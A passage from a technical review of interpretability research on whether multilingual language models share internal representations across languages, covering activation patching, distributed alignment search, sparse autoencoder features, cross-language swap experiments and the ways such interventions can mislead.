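Körner and colleagues also read through translations and found that some of the apparent improvements were changes in behaviour. For example, the unpatched model copied the French word "coin", which means "corner", into English unchanged. Patching can make the model translate such a word instead of copying it, or choose the meaning the dataset expects when a word has several. The higher probabilities in the earlier study may partly have similar causes, so the stronger evidence for a shared representation is that the averaged vectors work at all.

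These experiments support shared representations of simple nouns, most of which name things one can draw. They do not show how those representations are arranged, because each patch replaced all 4,096 coordinates of Llama 2 7B's vector. The languages could use some axes for the same part of the meaning and others for different parts.

### Finding which part of the vector has the effect

Even when a patch has the expected effect, the copied vector may contain something other than what the researcher intended to copy. *Language Defaults Before Content* addresses this by comparing vectors from different sources, called donors. The study took texts that a model translated well in one language direction and badly in another, and patched vectors from the successful run into the failing one. As a control, it used a vector from the successful translation of a different text.

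In the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, the two donors had almost identical effects at first. When the successful direction was into English, a score for overlap with the correct English translation rose from 8.0 at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16 with the matching donor, and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the unrelated one. Without the unrelated donor as a control, a researcher could have concluded that the patch at layer 16 transferred the content of the text, when it had only switched the output to English. The patch first transferred content at layer 17, where the matching donor began to do clearly better. In a reading test with four possible answers, accuracy with the matching donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with an unrelated donor never rose above about 26%.

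Another way to be more specific is to copy only part of the vector. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), a model had to infer from examples such as "water → eau" whether to answer in French or Spanish. The study identified a subspace of 92 dimensions, out of 4,096, related to this choice. Replacing only the vector's component in this subspace switched the output to the other language in about two thirds of cases, nearly as often as replacing the whole vector. Replacing the component in the other 4,004 dimensions never did. Most of the vector is therefore irrelevant to this choice, but 92 dimensions could still encode many different features.

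A patch may also succeed between models that have never shared weights. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted a rotation between the vectors of an English model and those of a separately trained German one. Patching a rotated English vector into the German model changed its answer to a factual question in 85% of cases. The two models arranged facts similarly, but the same coordinates did not have to mean the same thing in both, because the rotation translated between them. If a method fits a rotation or another map between two languages before patching, its success shows a similar arrangement, not a shared axis. Dumas and colleagues copied vectors without such a map, so their results are more direct evidence that languages use the same directions.

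### Swapping the projection on one axis

To change a single axis, a researcher can replace one vector's projection with another's. Let b be the vector from a base run, s the vector from a source run, and a an axis of length one. The edited vector is

b′ = b + (a·s − a·b) a

The new vector has the source's value along a and keeps the base's value along every direction perpendicular to a. For example, if b = (3, 4), s = (−1, 2) and a = (0.6, 0.8), the projections onto a are 5 for the base and 1 for the source. The swap subtracts 4a from b and gives b′ = (0.6, 0.8), whose projection onto a is 1. The projection onto the perpendicular axis (0.8, −0.6) is 0 both before and after the swap.

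*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to illustrate how much the choice of axis matters. The network takes two inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and should output "true" only if both are true. It first rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two internal numbers, then outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) become (−0.34, 0.94), which sum to 0.60, so the output is "false". The inputs (1, 1) become (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88, so the output is "true".

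Suppose a researcher wants to change only the first input from false to true in the first run's internal representation, (−0.34, 0.94). Along the axis (0.94, 0.34), the first run has a projection of 0 and the second a projection of 1. Replacing the first run's projection with the second's adds (0.94, 0.34), which gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output changes to "true". Copying only the first internal number from the second run instead gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the output remains "false", but this does not show that the network lacks a separate representation of the first input.

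Here the right axis follows from the weights. For a language model, Geiger and colleagues find it with distributed alignment search (DAS). In its one-dimensional form, DAS works as follows:

1. Take two sentences that differ only in the feature, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet".
2. Swap the projection on the current axis from the plural sentence into the run on the singular one.
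3. Measure the probability of the word that should now follow, "are".
4. Adjust the axis slightly to raise this probability, leaving the model's weights fixed, and repeat with other pairs.

The search minimises

− Σ log P(y_s | base sentence, after the swap)

where y_s is the word that fits the source sentence. The general method rotates the whole vector, swaps several of the rotated coordinates, and rotates it back.

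Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with other ways of choosing an axis, on 29 English grammar tasks. They scored each swap by a log odds-ratio:

score = log [P(y_b)/P(y_s)] before the swap + log [P(y_s)/P(y_b)] after it

where y_b is the word that fits the base sentence. If "is" has a probability of 60% and "are" 30% before the swap, and they have 20% and 70% afterwards, the score is log 2 + log 3.5 ≈ 1.9. A swap with no effect scores 0.

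In the five largest models, average scores were 8.9 to 10.7 for DAS, 3.4 to 3.7 for linear probes, and only 0.27 to 0.37 for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), barely above random axes. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the model's outputs and can learn effects that do not reflect the model's normal processing. But the low LDA scores matter for XLM-R because Chang and colleagues used LDA to find their position and part-of-speech axes.

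Editing along an LDA axis can barely change the output even when the axis separates classes well, because LDA favours directions with little variance within each class. In the earlier example, the means of nouns and verbs differed by 2 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second, but the LDA axis lay almost entirely along the second. Swapping the projections of an average noun and an average verb on that axis moves the first coordinate by only 0.15 and the second by 1.23. If later layers use mainly the first coordinate, the swap will do very little. A swap along the line through the two means would move the coordinates by the full 2 and 1. So XLM-R might still use part of speech even if an edit along Chang and colleagues' part-of-speech axis had no effect. But Arora and colleagues tested only English and only next-word models, so edits along XLM-R's axes could be more effective.

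### The same axis in fifteen languages

The largest test of single axes across languages is by Boguraev and colleagues, who used DAS on three constructions:

| Construction | English example | Next words compared | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / The men near the cabinet | is / are | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because | he / she | 13 |
| Embedded question | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop | 7 |

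In the last construction, "I know that she saw" needs an object, which could begin with "the", but "I know what she saw" can end there. English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian appear in all three constructions. The other eight languages are Spanish, Portuguese, Galician, Romanian, Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The four models are mGPT and Tiny Aya, which are explicitly multilingual, and the two smallest Llama 3.2 models.

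Boguraev and colleagues learned a separate axis for each language and construction, at every layer and at three places in the sentence, then used each axis unchanged in the other languages. For example, they took an axis learned on English sentences and ran the model on the Italian for "the man near the table" and "the men near the table". They copied the projection on the English axis from the plural Italian sentence into the singular one and measured how far the model's preference moved from "è" ("is") to "sono" ("are"). Each test used 100 sentence pairs that had not appeared in training.

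Boguraev and colleagues used two controls to test how specific the effects were. In one, the sentences stayed the same but the score compared unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give", which an axis for agreement should not affect. In the other, they applied an axis learned for one construction to another. Transfer between languages was significantly higher than both controls in every model, for every construction and at all nine sentence positions. As expected, the effects were strongest at the subject in early layers, at the middle of the sentence in middle layers, and just before the predicted word in late layers.

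Boguraev and colleagues also tested the axes with different verbs, such as "has" and "have", because an axis learned with "is" and "are" might encode those words instead of grammar. Such an axis could just raise the probability of "are" and its translations. For number agreement, transfer to other languages was again clearly above both controls. For embedded questions, transfer was above the other-construction control, but at most positions it was not significantly above the unrelated-word control. The pronouns have no suitable substitutes, so the evidence against word-specific axes is strongest for number agreement.

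An increase of one standard deviation in the syntactic distance between two languages lowered the transfer score by 0.32 to 1.04, depending on the construction and position. For number agreement at the subject, the score fell by 0.58, which makes the odds ratio about 44% smaller if the score uses the natural logarithm. Language families explained less, since transfer within a family was significantly higher than transfer in general only at some positions for number and gender, and at none for embedded questions.

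Transfer was strong both to and from some languages. These "hubs" tended to have syntax most similar to that of the other languages in the sample, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. In mGPT, the only model with open training data, the amount of training text in a language correlated weakly with its transfer for number and embedded questions, but strongly for pronoun gender (0.72). With 7 to 13 languages per construction, these correlations are very uncertain.

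It is also unclear whether syntax itself causes the gradient. Languages with similar syntax tend to share more related words and more tokens, and the study was too small to separate these factors. All of its sentences came from templates, which makes the pairs easy to compare but less varied than ordinary text.

### What partial transfer implies

Boguraev and colleagues' results fit neither a single shared axis for number nor a separate axis for each language. If all languages shared one axis and used it in the same way, an axis learned in English should work about as well in Farsi as one learned in Farsi, and syntactic distance should make no difference. If every language had its own separate axis, the English axis should do no better in Italian than the controls.

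They would fit axes that partly overlap. Suppose that number in B lies along an axis u, and that a singular and a plural sentence differ by Δ along it and not at all along other directions. The axis a, learned in A, forms an angle θ with u. The two sentences then differ by only Δ cos θ along a, and swapping that projection moves the vector by Δ cos θ in the direction of a. The part of this movement that lies along u is

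Δ cos² θ

The swap moves number in B by 75% of the full difference at 30 degrees, 50% at 45 degrees, and 25% at 60 degrees. If languages with similar grammar had axes at smaller angles, transfer would decline gradually as the grammars became less similar.

Besides overlap, another explanation could be that the two languages have identical axes but use them to different extents, for instance because B also encodes number on a second axis that the swap doesn't change. Or the swap might work perfectly for some sentences in B and not at all for others, which would make the average score look like partial transfer. Reporting the results for individual sentences, and the angles between axes learned in different languages, would help distinguish these cases.

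### How to compare the effects

Strong transfer in these experiments shows that an axis affects the same feature in both languages, but the sign could still be reversed, because both sentences in each swap come from the language being tested. On the reversed axis, plurals are at +1 in A and −1 in B. Copying the projection from a plural sentence in B into a singular one changes z from +1 to −1, which later layers treat as plural in B. The plural verb therefore becomes more likely, just as it would on a shared axis.

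Other edits can reveal the difference. The table shows how three edits would affect a singular, present-tense sentence in B. On the shared and reversed axes, z encodes grammatical number. In the last column, z encodes number in A and tense in B, where +1 means past tense.

| Edit | Shared axis | Reversed axis | Number in A, tense in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy z from a plural, present-tense sentence in B | towards plural | towards plural | no effect |
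| Add a fixed step in the direction of A's plurals | towards plural | further towards singular | towards past tense |
| Copy z from a plural sentence in A | towards plural | no effect | towards past tense |

The first edit identifies the tense axis but cannot distinguish the first two cases. The second edit can, and *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports such a test for English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, using a direction for subject number found in English sentences. Adding this direction to Spanish sentences with singular subjects made plural verbs more probable than singular ones, and subtracting it from sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. This rules out a reversed axis for this pair of languages in this model. The third edit tests functional interchangeability, meaning whether a value from one language can replace its counterpart in another.

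To decide whether an axis has the same function in two languages, a researcher should therefore make the same edit in both and measure the change in the contrast between the feature's values. For a feature f in language L, the effect is

E_L(f) = average of [log P(word with value 1) − log P(word with value 0)] after the edit, minus the same average before it

Both words come from language L. If the axis encodes number the same way in languages A and B, E_A(number) and E_B(number) should have the same sign and similar sizes, and the effects on control features, such as tense, should be close to zero in both.

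The control features are essential because an edit might change several things at once. Boguraev and colleagues' score compares only two words, so if an edit that made a verb plural also put it in the past tense, the score would not show the change of tense. Marinov and colleagues adopt a definition from Park and colleagues that helps in choosing controls. Two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. Not every pair of grammatical features meets this condition. Russian past-tense verbs show gender in the singular but not in the plural, so an edit that changes number ought to affect gender marking as well, and tense would be a better control.

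The sentences also have to require the feature. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the parts of a model that contribute to verb agreement in different languages. English marks agreement in the present tense only in the third person singular, and the parts used for English are much more similar to those used for languages with fuller verb conjugation in that context. Editing number might therefore affect the verb after "the man" but not after "I", since "I" and "we" both take "walk". Averaging over both contexts would make the axis seem less shared than it is.

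The size of an effect should be compared with a reference in each language, because a step of the same length can have a smaller effect where vectors are longer. One reference is the effect of an axis learned in that language. If the English axis has an effect of 2 in Farsi and the Farsi axis has an effect of 2.2, transfer is nearly complete, even if the English axis has an effect of 6 in English. If both axes have almost no effect in Farsi, the test cannot show whether the two languages share an axis. The effect of a random axis is the lower limit.

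No published comparison meets all these conditions for an axis with equal distributions. Boguraev and colleagues chose axes for their effect on the next word, so the projections onto them may be distributed very differently across languages. Running the same tests on a language-neutral axis would directly address the confound that Chang and colleagues described.

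## Sparse features that several languages share

Distributed alignment search requires the researcher to choose a feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits a model's vectors into thousands of directions without using labels, and the researcher then tries to find out what each direction encodes. Many of these directions are active in several languages, which makes them obvious candidates for shared features.

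### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

An SAE rewrites a vector h from one layer of a language model as

h = b + Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, fᵢ is its activation (how much of that direction the vector contains), b is a constant vector and ε is the error. In the simplest version, the SAE computes the activation as

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + cᵢ)

where wᵢ is a second direction, used to detect the feature, and cᵢ sets a threshold. Below the threshold, fᵢ is 0 and the feature is inactive.

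Training makes the error small while keeping most activations at 0. One way to do this is to minimise

‖ε‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where λ determines how strongly the SAE favours short descriptions. Suppose the available directions are (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector (3, 4) is 5 times the first direction, or 3 times the second plus 4 times the third. Neither description has any error, but the activations add up to 5 in one and 7 in the other, so training favours the description with a single feature. Other SAEs keep only the K largest activations and set the rest to 0.

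SAE features are usually easier to name than neurons. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A model can represent more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property across many neurons, so one neuron often helps represent several unrelated properties. An SAE has many more directions available. Brinkmann and colleagues' SAE has about 33,000 features, eight times the number of coordinates in the model's vectors. To name a feature, a researcher lists the texts on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common.

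### Why activity in two languages is not enough

An SAE activation is a projection with the low values cut off, so what holds for projections with equal distributions also holds for activations. A feature that detects high values of z on the reversed axis from the earlier example would be active on plural nouns in A and singular nouns in B, equally often and equally strongly in both languages. Reading the example texts in both languages would reveal the reversal. It would not show how later layers use the feature, because the activation depends only on h and the SAE's weights.

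Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* classifies features by their activity alone. It examines Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages, using an SAE with 16,384 features and about 1,000 sentences in each of 61 languages. It calls a feature universal if its activity is spread widely across writing systems. About 76% of the features were universal, and only 1.4% were specific to one language. Like the term "language-neutral", these figures describe how activity is distributed. The study did not test how changing a feature affects the model's output.

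The counts also depend on the method. A typical Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English. Before the study corrected for this difference, Irish accounted for 752 of the 941 features it classed as specific to one language.

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* tested whether features that are active across languages have the same effect in each. It looked for features that start a translation in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either Chinese or English. To pass, a feature had to be active in more than 60% of cases, and removing it had to change the model's later vectors in a nearly constant direction. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, 22 features passed in all four settings. The study then doubled each feature or set it to zero on 862 new examples and measured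 the translations with COMET, an automatic quality score.

Only one of the 22 features improved translation in every setting when doubled and worsened it in every setting when removed. It did the same in all 23 combinations of languages and instructions tested later. Most of the others had little effect anywhere, so their activity was a poor guide to whether the model used them. A few had large effects that changed sign between settings. The table shows how removing three of the features changed the COMET score.

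| Gemma 2 feature | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | Chinese to Japanese, Chinese instructions | Chinese to Japanese, English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, no. 5717 | −5.85 | −0.49 | −3.96 | −4.79 |
| Layer 9, no. 54 | −0.02 | +0.16 | −0.32 | +0.97 |
| Layer 25, no. 14186 | −9.12 | +1.61 | −5.72 | −7.59 |

Removing the last feature seriously damaged translation into Chinese and Japanese but slightly improved translation into English. The feature might help prevent the model from writing in English, which would be useful in three of the settings and harmful in the fourth. This result is closer than most to a natural example of the confound, but the study did not show that the feature's activations have the same distribution in all four settings, and the settings differ in more than one respect.

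Gemma 3 4B also had 22 recurring features, and the study again singled out one, but it stood out less. Six of the other 21 also helped when doubled and hurt when removed in all four settings, though their effects were mostly smaller. The number of recurring features that count as having a shared function therefore depends on how large an effect the researcher requires.

### Labels and the languages they cover

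Researchers usually have a language model write a short label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it most, rather than read the example texts for thousands of features themselves. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested such labels on Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Text can be converted from one alphabet to the other by fixed rules, without changing the words or the meaning.

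Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, then compared which features were active at the last token. The comparison used Jaccard similarity, the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. If two texts each activate 15 features and have 8 in common, their similarity is 8/22, or 0.36. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to some part of the meaning that stays the same when the language, alphabet and wording change.

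Karne's label test used features that were active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders". In a late layer, these features were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. In an early layer, they were inactive on about 21% of the Serbian sentences in either alphabet.

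The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably larger than the real one, because Karne chose features that were active on the English sentences. That choice does not favour either Serbian alphabet, so the difference between the two alphabets is more reliable evidence. English and Russian can share a feature that does not extend to a third language, and readers cannot tell this from the feature's label. When a feature is missing, the model may still represent the content through a related feature.

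### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues started from named grammatical features, as Chang and colleagues had done for XLM-R. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and of Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. Using annotated sentences in those languages, they trained a separate probe for each pair of concept and language, such as past tense in Turkish. They then ranked the SAE features by their effect on each probe and kept the top 32.

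For a given concept, two languages' lists of top features overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For two lists of 32, this means about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Because some features may affect many probes, the overlap between different concepts is a better baseline than the overlap between two random lists from a dictionary of 33,000, which would almost never share a feature. The overlap between different concepts averaged 13.9% and reached 40.6% for masculine gender and singular number, which words such as the French "il" express together.

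Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features in Llama reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of them reduced it to 64%, so a small set of widely shared features accounts for most of the effect.

This is an effect on probes, not on the model's output. Let a linear probe have weights u. Removing feature i from a vector changes the probe's score by

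−fᵢ (u·vᵢ)

None of these terms depends on the model's later layers, so the experiment shows only that probes in different languages rely on many of the same directions.

To test the model's own output, Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they changed one feature. They chose one multilingual feature for each value of tense, gender or number, selecting it for its ease of interpretation, and set it to a multiple of its highest recorded activation at each generation step. For example, Llama translated a present-tense sentence while they activated a past-tense feature. They then ran the finished translation through the unmodified model and used the probes to check whether the tense had changed.

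With 64 examples per setting, one feature was often enough to change the intended property in several languages, though for some concepts it often was not. Other grammatical properties rarely changed. These results are more informative about the confound than the probe experiment is, because the feature's effect had to pass through the later layers and appear in the words the model wrote. They fit Boguraev and colleagues' finding that axes learned in one language partly transfer to others.

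The comparison between languages is incomplete. Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the activation separately for some concepts and languages, so the same step did not have the same effect everywhere. The activations were often far above any natural value, which can push a model into states it would never reach on its own. The test covers only a few hand-picked features. Probes graded the output, so some of the changes counted may be probe errors.

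### When detection and effect come apart

Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features strongly affected the probes but did not similarly affect what the model wrote. They report this only as an anecdote and suspect that models represent a concept differently when understanding it and when producing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) supports the distinction with separate scores for how well a feature matches the input and how well it predicts its effect on the output. Features with high output scores were much better for changing what a model writes than those with high input scores, even if the latter looked relevant.

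*Language Defaults Before Content* gives a clear example. SAE features reproduced the directions between closely related languages but could not switch the output. The table compares these directions with the switch to English in the same model, Gemma 3 4B. R² measures how well the 50 most relevant features could reproduce the difference between two translation tasks' average vectors at the last token of the prompt. An R² of 1 would mean they reproduced all of it.

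| | R² with 50 features | Outputs switched by copying the whole vector | Outputs switched by editing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to English, layers 15–16 | 0.48–0.54 | 76–97% | none beyond the usual 0–5% |
| Nynorsk or Swedish, Ukrainian or Russian, layers 24–25 | 0.91–0.95 | 6–7% | none beyond the usual 0–3% |

The researchers edited the features by removing those of one language, adding those of the other, or doing both. For closely related languages, copying the entire vector had hardly any more effect, so the choice of features does not explain the failure. By layer 24, the vector at the last token of the prompt seems to have little influence on whether the model writes Ukrainian or Russian. The information that determines the language may lie at other tokens or be spread over several layers.

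By contrast, copying the whole vector usually switched the output to English, but the selected features captured only about half of the direction and could not produce the switch. An SAE can therefore miss a direction that affects the output, as well as find one that has no effect on it.

Individual neurons can also be shared across languages in their effect on a model's output. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* studied 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", at different points in the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. For each language and concept, the study selected the 500 neurons whose activity best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. It then set the neurons found with Spanish text to their typical values for the concept and had the model generate text without a prompt.

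After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about the concept mostly in Spanish, and after 400,000 steps, mostly in English. Neurons found with Swahili text never made the model write Swahili. The neurons therefore affected the topic even when the model wrote in a different language from the one used to find them, and the model tended to write in its most common languages. This is evidence that languages share the use of a group of neurons, but not that they share an axis. On average, only about one sixth of the top 500 neurons were the same for any two languages, and the experiment changed all 500 at once, so it cannot show which of them affected the English text.

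### Training an SAE to make languages look alike

If similar activity in two languages were good evidence of a shared function, making the activity more similar should make the features more interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang tested this with five models from four families, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each model solved the same school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and wrote out its reasoning in the language of the problem. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 of the 250.

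At each chosen layer, they trained two SAEs on vectors from the reasoning texts. Both allowed at most 128 active features per token. The ordinary one only had to rewrite the vectors accurately. The other also had to give similar activations to tokens from the same problem, whatever their language or position, and different activations to tokens from other problems. For a token i, this adds the contrastive loss

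−log [ Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) ]

where j runs over the other tokens from the same problem, k runs over all other tokens in the batch, and s is the cosine between two lists of activations divided by 0.1. Suppose a batch contains one other token from the same problem and two from different problems. If the cosines are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is about 0.04. If all three are 0.5, it is 1.1. Training therefore pulls the activations for one problem together and pushes those for different problems apart.

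This training changes the SAE but not the language model, whose internal vectors and answers stay the same. The SAE only describes those vectors differently, so any extra similarity comes from choosing directions along which the languages look more alike.

Bogdanov and Huang measured that similarity in two ways. One was the Jaccard similarity of the active features. The other was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of activations, X and Y. The rows of both tables are the same items in the same order, with one table for each language. After subtracting the mean from every column, linear CKA is

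CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is high if items that have similar activations in one language also have similar activations in the other. Unlike the covariance distance that Chang and colleagues used, it takes into account which vector belongs to which item.

CKA ignores rotations, so it equals 1 when one set of representations is a rotated copy of the other, or when one language reverses the sign of an axis. Two languages that use entirely different SAE features can also have a CKA of 1 and a Jaccard similarity of 0, provided that each feature in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Jaccard similarity is limited too, because it depends only on which features are active, not on how active they are or what they do.

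### Swapping activations between languages

The functional test used pairs of reasoning texts about the same problem, matched by counting tokens back from the end. To swap activations from, say, Chinese into English, Bogdanov and Huang did the following:

1. Encode the English and Chinese vectors with the same SAE.
2. Find the features that are active in both.
3. Replace the English activations of those features with the Chinese ones.
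4. Convert the result back into a vector and add the SAE's original error for the English text, so that the swap does not affect the part of the vector that the SAE failed to capture.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the prediction at the end of the reasoning with the original one.

They measured the disruption with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q:

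KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is 0 if the swap changes nothing. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% before the swap and 70% and 30% after it, the divergence is about 0.12. Because swapping more features usually disrupts the predictions more, Bogdanov and Huang divided the average divergence by the average number of swapped features. With 50 swapped features, a divergence of 0.12 becomes 0.0024 per feature. A lower value means the activations are easier to interchange.

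| Model | Active features shared, ordinary SAE | Average rise in CKA from contrastive training | Layers with less disruption per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | +0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | +0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | +0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | +0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | +0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Contrastive training raised CKA at nearly every layer of every model, but reduced the disruption at only 39 of the 78 layers. Llama had the largest rise in CKA, yet swaps in most of its layers became more disruptive. In layer 17, the share of features active in both languages rose from 6.1% to 9.2%, while the disruption per feature more than tripled.

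The ordinary SAEs already show that languages can share a feature without its values being interchangeable between them. In Gemma, around 90% of active features were shared, but swapping their activations changed the most likely next token in about a third of cases. The disruption per feature was slightly higher than in layers of other models where fewer than 15% of features were shared. It was lowest, on average, in layers where 15 to 60% of features were shared, and most of these layers were in Qwen. Going by overlap alone, we would have expected the least disruption in Gemma.

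### What the controls leave open

A low divergence might mean only that the swapped features have little effect. Bogdanov and Huang therefore repeated the swap at seven layers, once with activations from a different problem and once with the correct activations shuffled among the features. Across both types of SAE, activations from a different problem were more disruptive than the original swap in 12 of 14 comparisons, and shuffled activations were more disruptive in 13 of 14. This suggests that the features carry some information about the particular problem, though sometimes not much. In one Qwen3-4B layer, the ordinary SAE's disruption per feature was 0.0088 with the same problem and 0.0114 with a different one. In Gemma, a different problem was slightly less disruptive than the same one.

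The controls also complicate the result for Qwen. In the Qwen3-1.7B layer they tested, contrastive training reduced the disruption by about two thirds for all three kinds of swap:

| Activations swapped in | Ordinary SAE | Contrastive SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, other language | 0.0081 | 0.0026 |
| Different problem | 0.0092 | 0.0032 |
| Shuffled between features | 0.0194 | 0.0064 |

If contrastive training had mainly made the languages more interchangeable, the first row should have fallen more than the others. Instead, swaps became less disruptive in general. One possible reason is that contrastive SAEs reconstruct vectors less accurately, typically with 1.5 to 2 times the error, and the swap leaves that error unchanged. In two Qwen3-1.7B layers where the error was more than three times as large, the disruption fell by over 90%, more than in any other layer of that model. This can't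 fully explain the change, because Gemma's contrastive SAEs were also less accurate but made swaps more disruptive. In the Qwen3-4B layer, the disruption also fell more for same-problem swaps than for the other two kinds.

The reasoning texts also differ in wording, not only in language. The English solution might calculate the total first while the Chinese one starts with the price of a single item, so tokens at the same distance from the end may belong to different steps. The same-language control does not measure this effect because it swaps a text with itself, which changes nothing. A better control would swap between two different English solutions to the same problem. If that caused as much disruption as swapping between English and Chinese, the difference in language would not explain the disruption.

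The results also depend partly on how the vectors were scaled. Bogdanov and Huang trained the SAEs on vectors with every coordinate rescaled to a standard size, but used unscaled vectors for the main swaps. When they repeated the swaps with rescaled vectors at six layers, the advantage of contrastive training remained in both Qwen layers, but the conclusion changed in three of the four Llama and Phi layers. The repeat produced no valid swaps for Gemma, so its score of 0 out of 16 comes from only one version of the test. The results for Qwen are therefore better supported than those for the other models.

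In the study, the features shared most consistently across languages responded to the full stop before an answer, words such as "is" that introduce the answer, or the start of a reasoning step. These are plausible shared features, but they relate more to the layout of a solution than to the arithmetic. The study covers only one task, and larger models might behave differently.

### Similar answers and interchangeable values

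Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, found a closer connection between representation and function. They gave eight Gemma and Qwen models about 13,800 multiple-choice questions in each of 20 languages and measured how far a model's answers in two languages agreed beyond what its accuracy would lead one to expect:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

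If a model is right 80% of the time in both languages and each question has four options, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%. An observed agreement of 85% would then give κ ≈ 0.57. The adjustment is necessary because a model that is nearly always right in two languages will give the same answer to nearly every question in both, even if its mistakes are unrelated.

Mishra and colleagues also compared the vectors for translated sentences in some layers of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. After they subtracted the similarity of unrelated sentences, language pairs with more similar answers tended to have more similar vectors. They report this as some degree of correlation and do not claim causation.

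This result is compatible with Bogdanov and Huang's, partly because Mishra and colleagues compared language pairs within a model, while Bogdanov and Huang compared two descriptions of the same vectors. Choosing another SAE can raise the measured similarity without affecting the model's answers, but differences between language pairs reflect how the model processes those languages. A common cause, such as the amount of training text in both languages, could make both a pair's vectors and its answers more similar. The correlation also comes only from Qwen models, the family in which Bogdanov and Huang found that similarity and interchangeability improved together.

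"Functional similarity" also means something different in each study. Similar answers show that a model reaches the same result in both languages, whereas a successful swap shows that it can use an internal value from one language in the other. A model with the reversed axis can still choose the right verb in both languages. If only this one axis out of thousands were reversed, the model's vectors for translated sentences would also be very similar overall. Both of Mishra and colleagues' measures would then be high, but copying the value for a plural noun from A into B would make the model treat the noun as singular.

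## When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Suppose an axis is learned in English, and copying its value from a plural French sentence into a singular one makes the plural verb more likely. Later layers can then respond to the axis in French, but they may not do so when they process ordinary French text. The edit can combine values that never occur together in French sentences, and that combination may affect the output through a mechanism that ordinary French text never activates.

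### A network with three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The neuron h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

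Suppose a researcher copies values from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Copying h₃ changes the neurons from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Copying h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. But copying the projection on the axis (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out h₃, changes the neurons to (3, 2, 1), and the output also becomes 5. The two runs differ along this axis only because of h₁, but the edit also raises h₂ from 0 to 2, which changes the output.

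The same neurons can also lead to a mistake when comparing languages. Let the output be the score for plural verbs, with x = +1 in plural sentences and −1 in singular ones. English text sets the neurons to (x, x, 0) and French text sets them to (x, 0, x). Plural and singular English sentences differ along (1, 1, 0)/√2, and this axis controls agreement in English. Copying its value from a plural French sentence into a singular one changes the neurons from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The score rises from −1 to +1, the score of an unedited plural French sentence. But the edit raises the score through h₂, which French text never changes. French text affects the verb through h₃, which the edit leaves at −1.

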